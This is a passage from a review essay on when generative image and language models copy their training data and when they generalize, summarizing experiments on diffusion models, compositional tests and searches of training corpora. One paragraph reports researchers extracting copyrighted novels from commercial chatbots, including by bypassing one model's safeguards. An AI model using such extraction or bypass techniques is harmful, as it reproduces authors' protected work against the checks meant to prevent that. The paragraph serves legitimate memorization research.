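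| 3 | 4 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 32 | Unreliable |
| 9 or more | 256 or more | Not learned within 1 million |

The rule had little effect on when copying began. With N training images, copying began after about 35 × N^1.14 steps, or about 460,000 steps for 4,096 images. Wang and colleagues call the period between learning the rule and copying the "innovation window", because the network produces images that are both legal and new only during that period. If the rule is hard enough, copying begins before the network learns it. For groups of six pixels, this happened in networks trained on 1,024 or 2,048 images, but networks trained on 4,096 or more could learn the rule first. More data therefore helped mainly by delaying copying, which gave the network more time to learn the rule.

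Wang and colleagues saw the same two stages in GPT-style models, which generate one token at a time, and with other rules, including Sudoku. This suggests that the pattern is not specific to diffusion models, although these models were small and were trained repeatedly on the same puzzles.

They also found that the new images were mostly new arrangements of groups that occurred in the training data, and that the networks hardly ever produced a new legal group. But the training set almost certainly included every legal group already, because the rules that the networks learned allow at most 32 legal patterns per group, and 4,096 training images contain at least 24,576 groups. The experiment therefore shows that a network can recombine familiar parts according to a rule, but it is not evidence that a network cannot make new parts.

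Favero and colleagues ran a similar test with strings from an artificial grammar, whose rules combine symbols into small units and small units into larger ones. With a moderate amount of data, the model learned only the lowest-level rules before it began to copy its training data, but with more data it learned the whole grammar first. A model that learned only the low-level rules would produce strings whose short stretches look right but don't fit together, rather like Kamb and Ganguli's three-legged trousers.

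### Typical examples are copied first

Generative models start copying some training examples earlier than others. There are good reasons to expect models to copy unusual examples first. After a network has learned the general pattern, most of its remaining error comes from examples that don't fit, so further training should concentrate on them, as it does in networks that classify images. But a typical example consists of features that the network has been trained on many times, which should make it easier to reproduce.

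Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* that diffusion models copy typical examples first. They generated 20,000 strings using a hierarchy of rules in which each symbol expands into a pair, and made some rules more common than others. On average, the models copied strings built with common rules first. Duplicates could not explain this result, because all the strings were different.

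They then trained a model on 10,000 CelebA faces and used 40 labelled attributes, such as baldness and lipstick, to estimate how typical each face was. The model again copied typical faces earlier than less typical ones. This is a rough test, because a face can have common attributes and still look unusual.

Copying also began with parts. To measure this in the strings, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues had to allow for the fact that a model that follows the rules will sometimes produce a familiar part by chance. If f is the share of all legal parts that occur in the training set, and g is the share of the model's legal parts that do, the excess is

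λ = (g − f) / (1 − f).

If the training set contains 25 percent of the legal parts and 40 percent of the generated parts are also in it, then λ = 0.15/0.75 = 0.2, as if the model had copied one part in five. λ rose before the model copied any complete string.

As copying began, the models also overused the most common parts and underused the rare ones. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call the result "slop". The face models went through a similar phase, with generated faces drifting toward common attributes before copying rose sharply. Outputs can therefore become more typical and still pass a check for whole copies. In the experiments with strings, stopping training when the test error began to rise generally avoided this phase, but the margin could be small.

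More varied training data delayed copying, especially when the rare variations were at the top of the hierarchy. For photographs, this would mean that unusual kinds of object help more than unusual textures. It is unclear whether the same pattern holds for language models. Several earlier studies found that language models disproportionately reproduce rare texts, and Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues leave the question open for models that predict the next token.

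### Small changes to one architecture

Levine and Weiss trained variants of one U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and generated pictures from the same random starts. Among other changes, they varied the number of pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network so that later filters cover a wider area of the original.

| Version of the U-Net | Generated pictures |
|---|---|
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training faces |
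| Three pooling layers (the usual setting) | New, fairly realistic faces |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Three, with fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Three, with circular padding | Images that ignore where facial features belong |

Channels are the parallel sets of features that a network computes, and circular padding makes the edges of the image wrap around. All five networks had the same data, and the last two versions have the same window size as the usual one, so neither data alone nor window size alone can explain the differences.

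The comparison has a weakness, though. Levine and Weiss trained every network for 500 passes through the faces and did not report how the pictures changed during training. Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger networks start copying sooner, and an extra pooling layer usually makes a U-Net larger. The network with four pooling layers may therefore have reached a stage that the usual version would reach later. This difference in timing is a weaker explanation for the distorted faces.

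To explain how an architecture can determine the output, Levine and Weiss worked out what three simple types of denoiser would generate:

- A linear denoiser generates a multidimensional bell curve with the mean and covariance of the training distribution. If it has to squeeze the image through a bottleneck of K numbers, the bell curve varies in only K directions.
- A denoiser that is a polynomial of degree d generates a distribution whose log probability is a polynomial of degree d + 1. The result depends only on the moments of the training distribution up to order 2d, meaning the averages of products of up to 2d pixel values.
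- A nonlinear denoiser with a bottleneck of h numbers generates items that lie on a surface with at most h dimensions. If the real data need more dimensions, the model cannot match them.

The linear case is easy to check with one number per item. Suppose that dataset A has half its items at −1 and half at +1, and that dataset B has three quarters at 0 and one eighth each at −2 and +2. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best linear denoiser is the Wiener filter, which depends on nothing else about the data. For both datasets it multiplies the noisy value x by 1/(1 + σ²), which gives the score

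[x/(1 + σ²) − x]/σ² = −x/(1 + σ²).

This is exactly the score of a standard bell curve with noise added, so both models generate the same bell curve. About 38 percent of its samples fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where dataset A has no points, so they are new, but wrong for a model of dataset A.

A cubic denoiser could distinguish the two datasets, because the average fourth power is 1 in A and 4 in B. But the polynomial theorem is best treated as an approximation, because its proof assumes that the functions fitted at different noise levels all belong to one distribution. This is true in the linear case but generally false for higher degrees.

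Levine and Weiss also trained these simple denoisers on the 1,000 faces. A polynomial of degree 27 produced some images that closely resembled training faces and others that were new. A fully connected network with layers 1,000 units wide reproduced the training faces, while versions with layers 500 and 100 units wide produced new faces with less detail. So a network without built-in locality can produce new images if it is too narrow to store the training images. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only when its inductive bias suits the training distribution.

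### Models with no training images in common

The most direct way to test whether an output depends on particular training images is to replace all of them. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023) removed duplicates from a collection of faces, trained two U-Nets on non-overlapping parts of it, and gave both the same random starting noise.

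When trained on up to 100 faces each, the two networks reproduced their own training images, so their outputs differed. With 1,000 faces, the outputs resembled training faces but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble images in either training set. Copying seems unlikely to explain this similarity, since the two training sets had no images in common.

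Favero and colleagues compared two networks throughout training, each with its own set of 2,048 faces. The networks produced nearly the same images until copying began, and then each moved toward its own training set. Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, measured how much information a single output gives about which model produced it. With four equally likely models that each copied a different training set, one output would be enough to identify its model, which amounts to two bits of information. The output would give no information if all four models generated the same distribution. In models trained on 10 to 100,000 ImageNet pictures, this information fell gradually as the training set grew. Once it had fallen enough for copying to stop, the pictures were new but blurred, and they became more realistic as the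 training set grew further.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the agreement to a strong inductive bias. Their networks break up each noisy image into patterns and suppress the weak ones. The Wiener filter does this too, but the networks' patterns adapt to the image. They are ripples that follow its outlines and fill its smooth areas. This works well for photographs. When the researchers trained networks on artificial images for which other patterns would have been better, the networks still partly used the ripples and removed noise less well.

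Agreement between two models does not show that they are right, since two networks that always produced a plain grey square would agree perfectly. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge this. They define generalization as independence from the particular training set and treat errors that both models share separately.

Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, calculated how far apart the two can be. In their simplest case, each item has d numbers that vary independently with a variance of 1, except that one hidden factor adds variance β along a single direction. In a social network, for example, such a factor might be the community to which each person belongs. Two linear models, each trained on n separate items, start to agree on this direction only when

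n/d > 1/β².

If β = 0.5, that takes more than four items per dimension. With 3.9 items per dimension, the formulas give a similarity of more than 0.9 between the two models' outputs, but essentially no overlap between the models' estimates of the main direction. With 16, the outputs have a similarity of more than 0.98, but the estimated directions have an overlap of only 0.67. The outputs agree because the hidden factor affects only one direction out of many.

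Maillard and Goldt found signs of the same separation in diffusion models trained on CelebA, including in images that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated. After they adjusted for the broad patterns of light and dark that dominate all photographs, agreement on the main hidden factor appeared suddenly as the training set grew, while the outputs gradually became more similar. They also point out that two models can agree because both leave out the same kinds of item.

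The test is therefore strong evidence that outputs are not copies, but much weaker evidence that a model has learned the whole training distribution. If two networks produce the same new face after seeing different people, that face must depend on what the two training sets have in common and on the biases the networks share, as one would expect of a new member of a familiar category.

### From small models to large ones

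The rule of 300 steps per image may not hold for Stable Diffusion. Its training set of more than 2 billion images is about 60,000 times as large as the largest one that Bonnaire and colleagues used, and the number 300 depends on the network and the training algorithm. Even the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was enough to make Marion and Wu's double descent disappear. If the rule did hold, copying would start after some 600 billion steps, far more than anyone could run.

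The rule also describes training sets as a whole, but large collections are uneven. Stable Diffusion reproduced *The Scream* despite its large training set. A famous painting may appear many times in such a set, and earlier studies found that image models reproduce duplicated pictures more readily. Most of these experiments used models without text prompts, but a detailed prompt may match only a handful of training images, and a model could copy those long before it copied typical ones.

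Scale can also change which architecture works best. Three pooling layers worked well for a model trained on 1,000 small images of faces, but that is little evidence of what would suit a large transformer trained on billions of captioned pictures. The finding that data, training time and architecture interact is more likely to apply to the larger model than any of the specific settings.

Larger versions of the same experiments would still not settle whether models can produce new categories. Wang and colleagues count any image that breaks the rule as an error. FID gets worse when outputs depart from the training distribution, whether they are failures or good pictures of something new, so a face model that invented an appealing new kind of creature would get a worse score.

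## Tests on kinds of object the model never saw

An experimenter can test whether a model produces a new kind of object by choosing the kind in advance and leaving it out of the training data. For example, if a model was trained on handwritten digits but no letters, any letter it generates is new to it, yet people can still recognize the letter and judge its quality.

### Looking for letters among digits

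The idea grew out of an experiment with no target chosen in advance. In *Digits that are not*, Kazakçı, Cherti and Kégl (2016) trained an autoencoder, a network that turns an image into a code and then reconstructs the image from the code, on MNIST digits. They gave it a random image, fed the reconstruction back in, and repeated this until the picture stopped changing. Many of the results were unfamiliar symbols made of digit-like strokes, which might have been digits in some imaginary culture. They grouped similar symbols using k-means and called the clusters new types. This is a little generous, because k-means divides any collection into groups.

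In *Out-of-class novelty generation* (2016), Cherti, Kégl and Kazakçı added a way to keep score. They trained nearly 1,000 models on digits, using generative adversarial networks (GANs) and three types of autoencoder with many different settings, and generated 1,000 images from each. A separate classifier, trained on the ten digits and on 26 letters from Google Fonts, then looked for letters. One of their scores was

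½ × (share of outputs that the classifier calls a letter with over 95 percent confidence) + ½ × diversity,

where diversity is 1 if the classifier's best guesses at a letter are spread evenly over the alphabet, and 0 if they are all the same letter.

The classifier has no way to answer "neither", so it can mistake noise for letters. The diversity term makes this worse. As the formula is written, a model that produces no convincing letters at all can still score 0.5 if the classifier's guesses are scattered evenly. Cherti and colleagues therefore tried other scores too, including "objectness", which is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. They also estimated how probable real letters or real digits would be under each model. Then they looked at the outputs of the 20 best models on each score and labelled each model by what it mostly drew:

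| Score used to pick 20 models | Letters | Digits | Noise or no symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident letters, plus diversity | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Average probability of the likeliest letter, plus diversity | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Objectness, with a letter classifier | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Likelihood of real letters | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Likelihood of real digits | 0 | 17 | 3 |

One of the best models was a sparse autoencoder, which uses only a few of its code numbers for each image. Several models drew enough letters for the researchers to write sentences containing the whole alphabet, although most of the generated symbols were neither letters nor digits.

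A model trained only on digits can draw letters, but this is weaker evidence of novelty than it seems. Cherti and colleagues used letters to choose the models, and report that the vast majority of standard designs do not produce new classes by themselves. Some letters are also hardly new to a model trained on digits. A classifier trained only on letters mistook many 6s for b's.

Cherti and colleagues also argue that likelihood is the wrong goal for generating new classes. A letter is by definition improbable under a distribution of digits, so a model that fits the digits better should draw fewer letters. The last row of the table is consistent with this. But if the training set contained hundreds of alphabets, a new alphabet could be quite probable under a distribution over alphabets, as in Jern and Kemp's account of category generation.

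The test also counts only the kind of novelty that the experimenters had in mind. A plausible digit from a made-up numeral system is scored as a failure, so a model with a low score may still have invented something.

### Six dots

A less demanding test withholds values of an attribute instead of whole classes. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) trained GANs and variational autoencoders, which generate images from random codes, on pictures that all contained the same number of coloured dots. After training on hundreds of thousands of pictures with six dots, a model produced pictures with four to nine. *Negative Data Augmentation* (2021) reports a range of two to eight in the same test. Using pictures with four, five and seven dots during training as examples of what not to generate corrected this.

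A picture with seven dots is unlike anything in the training set, but it is a mistake because the rule was six dots. Zhao and colleagues saw similar blurring with partly red discs. When half the training discs were 30 percent red and half were 40 percent, the most common output was 35 percent, which never occurred in training. When the two values were 30 and 90 percent, the outputs stayed near one or the other. Models of this kind therefore fill small gaps between training values but not large ones, much as Chen's smoothed networks do.

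The researchers then withheld some combinations from training. In one dataset, each picture showed a three-digit number, and only some of the 1,000 possible numbers appeared in training. Models trained on 10 to 20 numbers reproduced those and almost no others, while models trained on about 100 produced many new ones. The size of the network and the number of pictures made little difference. According to the researchers' online summary of *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, a network trained to tell the combinations used in training from the others did so perfectly. This suggests that the generative models could have remembered which combinations they had seen.

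Zhao and colleagues point out that filling in missing combinations can be unwelcome, giving the example that swans are not black. Black swans do live in Australia, however. As with the leg counts of birds and cats, the data alone may not show whether to fill the gap.

### Three attributes with two values each

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) runs the test on diffusion models with a small set of combinations. Each picture shows one object, a circle or a triangle, which is red or blue and large or small, so there are eight combinations. The model trains on pictures of four of them, each labeled with its shape, color and size. The researchers then request the other four by label.

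| Attributes to change from the nearest training combination | Combinations |
|---|---|
| None (used in training) | Large red circle, large red triangle, large blue circle, small red circle |
| One | Large blue triangle, small red triangle, small blue circle |
| Two | Small blue triangle |

The model learned to draw the combinations in that order. It drew rough shapes and sizes by about the fourth pass through the data, but most objects were still red after ten passes. It drew the combinations one change away correctly at around the 20th pass, and the small blue triangle appeared rather suddenly at around the 40th.

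Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by multiplying the probabilities of the three attributes, because a picture is correct only if all three are. Suppose a half-trained model gets shape and size right with a probability of 0.98 each, but colour with a probability of only 0.1. The average of the three is 0.69, while the product is 0.10. When colour improves, the product rises sharply, even though shape and size have changed little.

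They also give a simple model of the delay. If the network has a probability p of picking up each of n abilities at every step, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

[1 − (1 − p)^t]^n.

With p = 0.05, it takes 45 steps to reach 90 percent for one ability and 66 steps for three. Needing several abilities at once therefore delays success, but not enormously. In the experiment, much of the wait was for colour alone, probably because three of the four training combinations were red. The lopsided training set explains the slow progress better than multiplication does, although multiplication explains why the progress was hard to see.

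The choice of the four training combinations matters more than their number. Okawa and colleagues also trained a model on large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. Every size, color and shape still appears, but the only small objects are triangles. When they asked for a small circle, the model drew a small triangle. It made the same mistake after further training with large blue triangles, which differ from the small ones only in size.

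Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, repeated the design on shapes, and on faces that varied in gender, hair colour and smile. A diffusion transformer could draw the withheld combinations. MaskGIT, which predicts image patches as entries from a fixed list of codes, struggled, especially with combinations that differed in two attributes from those in training. They swapped one component at a time and traced most of the difference to whether a model predicts continuous numbers or discrete codes. The diffusion model also generally failed on unseen combinations when they left out each label at random 10 percent of the time, and captions on the web presumably leave out much more.

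In the three-attribute example, the evidence suggests that a diffusion model with complete labels will produce the three combinations one change away from the training data, and also the small blue triangle if training goes on long enough. This depends on each attribute having varied separately in training.

These tests don't show whether a model could produce green or striped triangles. Green would be a new value of a known attribute. Stripes would be a new attribute, which the experimenters could not have requested because the label has no entry for it. The experimenters' description of the data already implied all eight combinations, so a model that generates the unseen ones has produced new members of a family that the experimenters defined.

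### New combinations and new values in 2026

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) used larger grids in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* They combined ten colours with ten counts, ten positions or ten colours of a second object, which gives 100 pairs each time. They withheld 10 to 80 pairs and trained models on 10,000 to 100,000 pictures. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell as they withheld more, and larger training sets helped only somewhat. Pairs of colours were the easiest and positions the hardest. With half the pairs withheld, wrong counts were usually off by one and wrong colours were similar to the correct ones, but wrong positions followed no clear pattern.

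Their work also shows that a model can be accurate without understanding. In a separate test with no withheld pairs, models trained on 2,000 pictures almost always drew the requested number of objects, because they had memorized the pictures. Accuracy dropped sharply at 10,000 and 50,000 pictures, which were too many to memorize but too few to learn counting from. It recovered at 100,000.

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested new combinations and new values with the same kind of model. For combinations, they used simple objects in four shapes and at least eight colours, and kept the number of training pictures at about 15,000. Accuracy depended on how many colours each shape had appeared in. The models got about 40 percent of the withheld combinations right with an average of two colours per shape, and all of them with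 six or more. Extra pictures of the same combinations brought no consistent gain, which fits what Zhao and colleagues found in much older models.

Some pairs of attributes were far harder to combine. When Sethi and colleagues combined shape with count, the models produced the right shape only 10 percent of the time on unseen pairs, even when the training set included three quarters of all pairs. In most of the pictures, objects touched and merged.

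New values were a different matter. The models in this table learned one attribute each:

| Attribute | Values used in training | Accuracy on unseen values inside the range | Accuracy on values outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of a circle | 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | A central square | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100% | 68.0% |
| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | Not tested | 52.5% |

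The averages conceal large differences between attributes and between training runs. For size, every training run succeeded up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed from 27 on, so the models could go slightly beyond their data. Rotation varied from run to run. Out of ten networks with the same design and data, four drew every missing angle correctly and three were badly wrong. Angles are a special case, because they wrap around and no missing angle is more than 45° from one in the training data. When asked for zero circles, one model drew between one and three. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures did not extend the range for any of the four attributes. A much larger network helped on average with count and position, but not with size or rotation.

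Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, offer a mathematical reason why some combinations are so hard. They study a common recipe for combining two changes that a model has learned separately:

p(x with both changes) ∝ p(x with change 1) × p(x with change 2) / p(x with neither).

For a diffusion model, this means adding the two score functions and subtracting the one for no change. Suppose a blood measurement averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each of two drugs raises the average by 3. The formula gives a sensible average of 6 for both drugs together. But only about one patient in 740 on a single drug has a reading of 6 or more, so the network had very few examples from which to learn the score there. Soiffer and colleagues find that the resulting error in the estimated score often outweighs the errors that better sampling methods can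 correct, and conjecture that no sampling method can efficiently get around it in such cases.

The kind of locality that *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* describes might help when the two changes affect different parts of a picture, because each part could still resemble the training data. It would not help with the drugs, which both act on the same number.

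### Models trained on the web

All of these experimenters knew what their training sets contained. With a commercial image generator, nobody outside the company can be sure that a class or combination is missing from the training data, and the company may not know either. For example, Okawa and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced lizards in unusual colours but, when asked for a panda in a new colour, tinted the background or the lighting. They reasonably suspect that the model had never trained on pictures of coloured pandas, but they didn't check the training data, which might have included lizards in those unusual colours.

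The standard tests for these systems do not withhold anything from the training data. GenEval, for example, checks whether pictures match the objects, numbers, colours and positions in a prompt. Jeong and colleagues note that text-to-image models score above 80 percent on its single-object tasks and often below 50 percent when a prompt involves several objects. Newer systems do much better. *EPIC* (2026), which uses a language model to guide an image generator, reached 90.0 percent overall and treats the test as largely saturated. Its harder successor, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts that each combine three to ten elements, according to *UniEvo-VL* (2026). In *CAST* (2026), the image generator FLUX.2-dev scored nearly perfectly on 18.8 percent of those prompts, and Qwen-Image-2512 on 11.6 percent.

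These scores measure how well a system follows instructions, but as Sethi and colleagues point out, they can't show whether it is generalizing or retrieving familiar patterns. Failures are easier to interpret, since a model that can't draw nine cups has not learned to count to nine, whatever was in its training data. Sethi and colleagues tested eight pretrained text-to-image models on simple tasks of their own design. None followed the requested size, and the best drew the right number of objects 58 percent of the time.

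A researcher who has the training captions can at least search them. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* searched the captions for a model trained on Flickr pictures, using prompts such as a cow jumping over a candlestick. Two captions matched both keywords, but neither described a cow jumping over anything. One described a page of heraldic crests, with a cow on one crest and a candlestick on another. For SDXL, a larger public model given the same prompts, the paper lists whether the training data contained a match as unknown. Even a complete search would miss things that are in a picture but not in its caption.

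Withholding objects by date would avoid some of this work. In their slides on the digit experiment, *Out of class novelty generation, an experimental foundation* (2017), Cherti and colleagues suggest training a model on fashion up to 2000 and testing it on later styles, or training it on baroque and classical music and looking for romantic music. Experimenters would then only need to check when each item was made, although web pages often give the wrong date or none.

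## Comparing outputs with training corpora

Researchers can also search an existing model's training data for its outputs. This works for models too expensive to retrain for an experiment, and it is the most direct test of the simplest claim about generative models, that their outputs are copies.

### Copied images

In late 2022 and early 2023, two groups searched for copies among the outputs of an early version of Stable Diffusion. Somepalli and colleagues generated a picture from each of 9,000 random training captions and compared the results with 12 million training images. About 170 of the generated pictures (1.88 percent) had a similarity score above 0.5, and many of these reproduced an object or a background from a training image. None matched the image whose caption was the prompt. However, some phrases were tied to particular images. For example, captions containing "Canvas Wall Art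 Print" produced the same sofa about 20 percent of the time.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for near-identical copies of whole pictures. They focused on the 350,000 most duplicated training images, where they expected to find copies, and generated 500 pictures from each caption, or 175 million in all. They found copies of 109 training images. More than half of these showed a recognizable person, and most of the rest were products, logos or posters.

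The two results seem hard to reconcile because the groups counted different things. Somepalli's group counted outputs that shared any part with a training image, and some of their 170 pictures may have resembled training images without copying them. Nasr's group counted training images, each of which the model may have reproduced many times, and ignored partial copies. For example, a recognizable portrait of Barack Obama didn't count because it was not close to any particular photograph. Together, the studies suggest that this model reused pieces of popular images fairly often and reproduced whole pictures very rarely.

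Nasr and colleagues found that Imagen, a larger model from Google, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images in its training set. This rate is much higher than Stable Diffusion's, but Stable Diffusion was tested on its 350,000 most duplicated images, a less extreme group. Imagen also reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images in its training set, each of which occurred only once, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual. The researchers attribute the difference to Imagen's greater size and its longer training on a smaller dataset. By contrast, Somepalli and colleagues found no significant copying in 100,000 pictures they generated with a model trained on ImageNet.

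All of these systems are several years old, so the rates say little about today's image generators.

### Duplicated examples

Both groups suspected that models mainly copy what they have been trained on many times. In the part of the data that Somepalli and colleagues searched, the images that Stable Diffusion came closest to copying occurred 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 times for a random image. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues recovered occurred at least 100 times, but this is weaker evidence because they had started with heavily duplicated images.

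Removing duplicates is a better test of whether they cause copying. Nasr's group trained 16 small diffusion models on halves of CIFAR-10, generated about a million pictures, and found copies of 1,280 training images, or roughly 2.5 percent of the collection. They then removed 5,275 near-duplicates and trained again, and the new model copied 986 images. Duplicates therefore explain some of the copying, but more than three quarters remained.

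Duplication alone also can't fully explain copying, as Somepalli and colleagues point out. If every image in a collection appeared 1,000 times, a model trained for the same number of steps would come out the same as if each had appeared once. Duplication matters when some images appear far more often than others and so get a larger share of the training. The researchers' own models also copied freely when trained on a few hundred pictures that were unlikely to include duplicates, as one would expect from the experiments on training time.

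Some images seem to be easy for any model to copy. Nasr and colleagues compared the 1,280 images that one model had copied with 361 that a generative adversarial network had copied, and found 244 on both lists. If each model had copied images at random, about 10 would have been on both.

As its training set grows and a model shifts from copying images to generating new ones, it can also produce what Pham calls spurious samples. These match no training image, but the model produces them repeatedly. Someone who searched only the training data would count them all as new.

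### Copied books

More recently, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3. Books3 is a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have trained on. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given the text just before it, had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly. This standard is demanding, because a model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.8 would produce all 50 only about once in 70,000 attempts.

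On average, there was very little memorization. Even Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorized only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3. But it had memorized practically all of *1984* and of the first Harry Potter book. This table shows how much of two books each model would reproduce, passage by passage, with at least the given probability:

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
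|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All three models trained on Books3, which contains both books, yet they memorized almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta. The two larger Llama models each memorized less than 2 percent of most of the 200 books. Even this probably overstates the typical case, because the researchers chose half of the books by hand and included popular titles they expected models to have memorized well.

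A good language model might also predict a passage it has never seen, so Cooper and colleagues checked for false positives. They tested the Llama models on books published after the models' training ended, and found nothing except copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a model not trained on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, which is in Books3. It could reproduce only four short passages, all well-known quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had presumably learned them from other sources, where they appear many times.

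Commercial chatbots' safeguards against reproducing books did not always work in 2025. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word, and Grok 3 to reproduce 70.3 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of it, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers tried 11 copyrighted books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, and in most of these experiments they recovered 10 percent of the book or less.

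These results come from deliberate attempts to extract copies, so they are weak evidence of how often a chatbot copies when someone asks for a new story. But they do show that language models store more than general patterns, and that the same model can store almost all of one novel and very little of another.

### How long a match has to be

The amount of copying researchers report depends heavily on the shortest match they count. A 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that language models given further training on one author's novels could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some other copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure is invalid because it counts any match of five words or more.

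The researchers split each book into excerpts, generated 100 passages for each, and pooled all the matches. For a book with 300 excerpts, that is 30,000 passages, or about 100 times as much text as the book. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could easily turn up by chance in that much text. The usual minimum length for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, which could supply some of the wording. The researchers removed five-word phrases that appeared in the prompt, but Cooper doubts that this was enough and notes that they ran no tests on books the models could not have seen.

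Cooper helped write both of the book studies above, so is hardly neutral, and also accepts that some of the matches in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* are real copies hundreds of words long. But the objection to five-word matches is strong, because ordinary writing contains many short sequences that somebody has written before.

### New sentences from familiar word pairs

In 2023, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues published the first systematic study of copying by language models, *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* They trained three kinds of language model on 103 million words of Wikipedia and ran a set of tests called RAVEN on these models and on GPT-2, which had been trained on 7.7 billion words from the web. They gave each model 1,000 openings from documents it had not seen and had it continue each for about 1,000 words. They then compared the model's text with the human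 continuations of the same documents.

These are the shares that had never occurred before, for the models trained on Wikipedia:

| Unit | Human text | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word sequence | 6% | 2–3% |
| Three-word sequence | 31% | 17–22% |
| Two words in a particular grammatical relation | 13% | 7–8% |
| Grammatical structure of a whole sentence | 82% | 83–87% |

The models were more conservative than people in combining words, but their sentence structures were new at least as often. Their sequences of more than six words were nearly always new, and were new more often than those in the human text. GPT-2 showed the same pattern.

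The human column also helps test the claim that models only recombine familiar parts. If the parts are pairs of words, the claim was also true of 94 percent of what people wrote. It can distinguish models from people only if it refers to larger parts, and models reused those about as much as people did, or less.

Long sequences are a weak test of originality. Replacing every seventh word of a copied article would break up every seven-word sequence in it, but the article would still be copied. The result for short sequences depends on how many tokens the model can choose from at each step. McCoy and colleagues followed common practice and limited the choice to the 40 most probable. When they removed this limit, the models produced more new sequences than people at every length. But every change of setting that raised novelty also lowered quality, at least by their rough measure of how predictable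 the text was to another model.

Copying was rare, but some copied passages were very long. Fewer than 5 percent of ten-word sequences in the generated text appeared in the training data, yet GPT-2 several times reproduced a passage of more than 1,000 words. Duplicates in the training data again seem to be the main reason. Copied 100-word passages appeared there more than ten times on average, while a typical passage of that length appeared once. The Wikipedia data include 159 articles about individual years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and these articles share many sentences. All three models reproduced one 100-word passage that occurs 56 times in the data.

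GPT-2 also made up words, such as "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness". By the researchers' count, 96 percent of its new words were well formed, compared with 99 percent of those in human text. But about 7 percent of its new words clearly didn't suit their context, compared with 0.1 percent in human text. When it introduced a new acronym along with the full name, the letters matched the name only 28 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent in human text.

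GPT-2 dates from 2019, and current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. But it still shows that a model trained only to predict text can produce words and sentence structures that are not in its training data.

### Rare phrases and creative phrases

Later search programs could cover trillions of tokens, and researchers began using the results to score creativity. Lu and colleagues introduced the best-known score, the Creativity Index, in 2025. It rates a text highly if few of its fragments occur in a very large reference corpus.

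Saakyan and colleagues checked the index against the preferences of three expert writers, who compared trained writers' imitations of famous authors with those by language models. The experts tended to prefer passages with a higher index, with an odds ratio of 1.66, where 1 would mean no relationship. Novelty ratings from GPT-5 predicted the preferences slightly better, with an odds ratio of 1.88, and the researchers detected no further contribution from the index after accounting for these ratings. Because every pair contained one human passage and one model passage, the index may partly have measured whatever makes human prose recognizable, and the experts may have preferred that prose for other reasons.

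In the main study, professional writers rated individual phrases in 100 passages of fiction. Fifty passages came from the *New Yorker*, and two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the other 50 from summaries of the same stories. Together, this study and a small follow-up collected 8,618 ratings.

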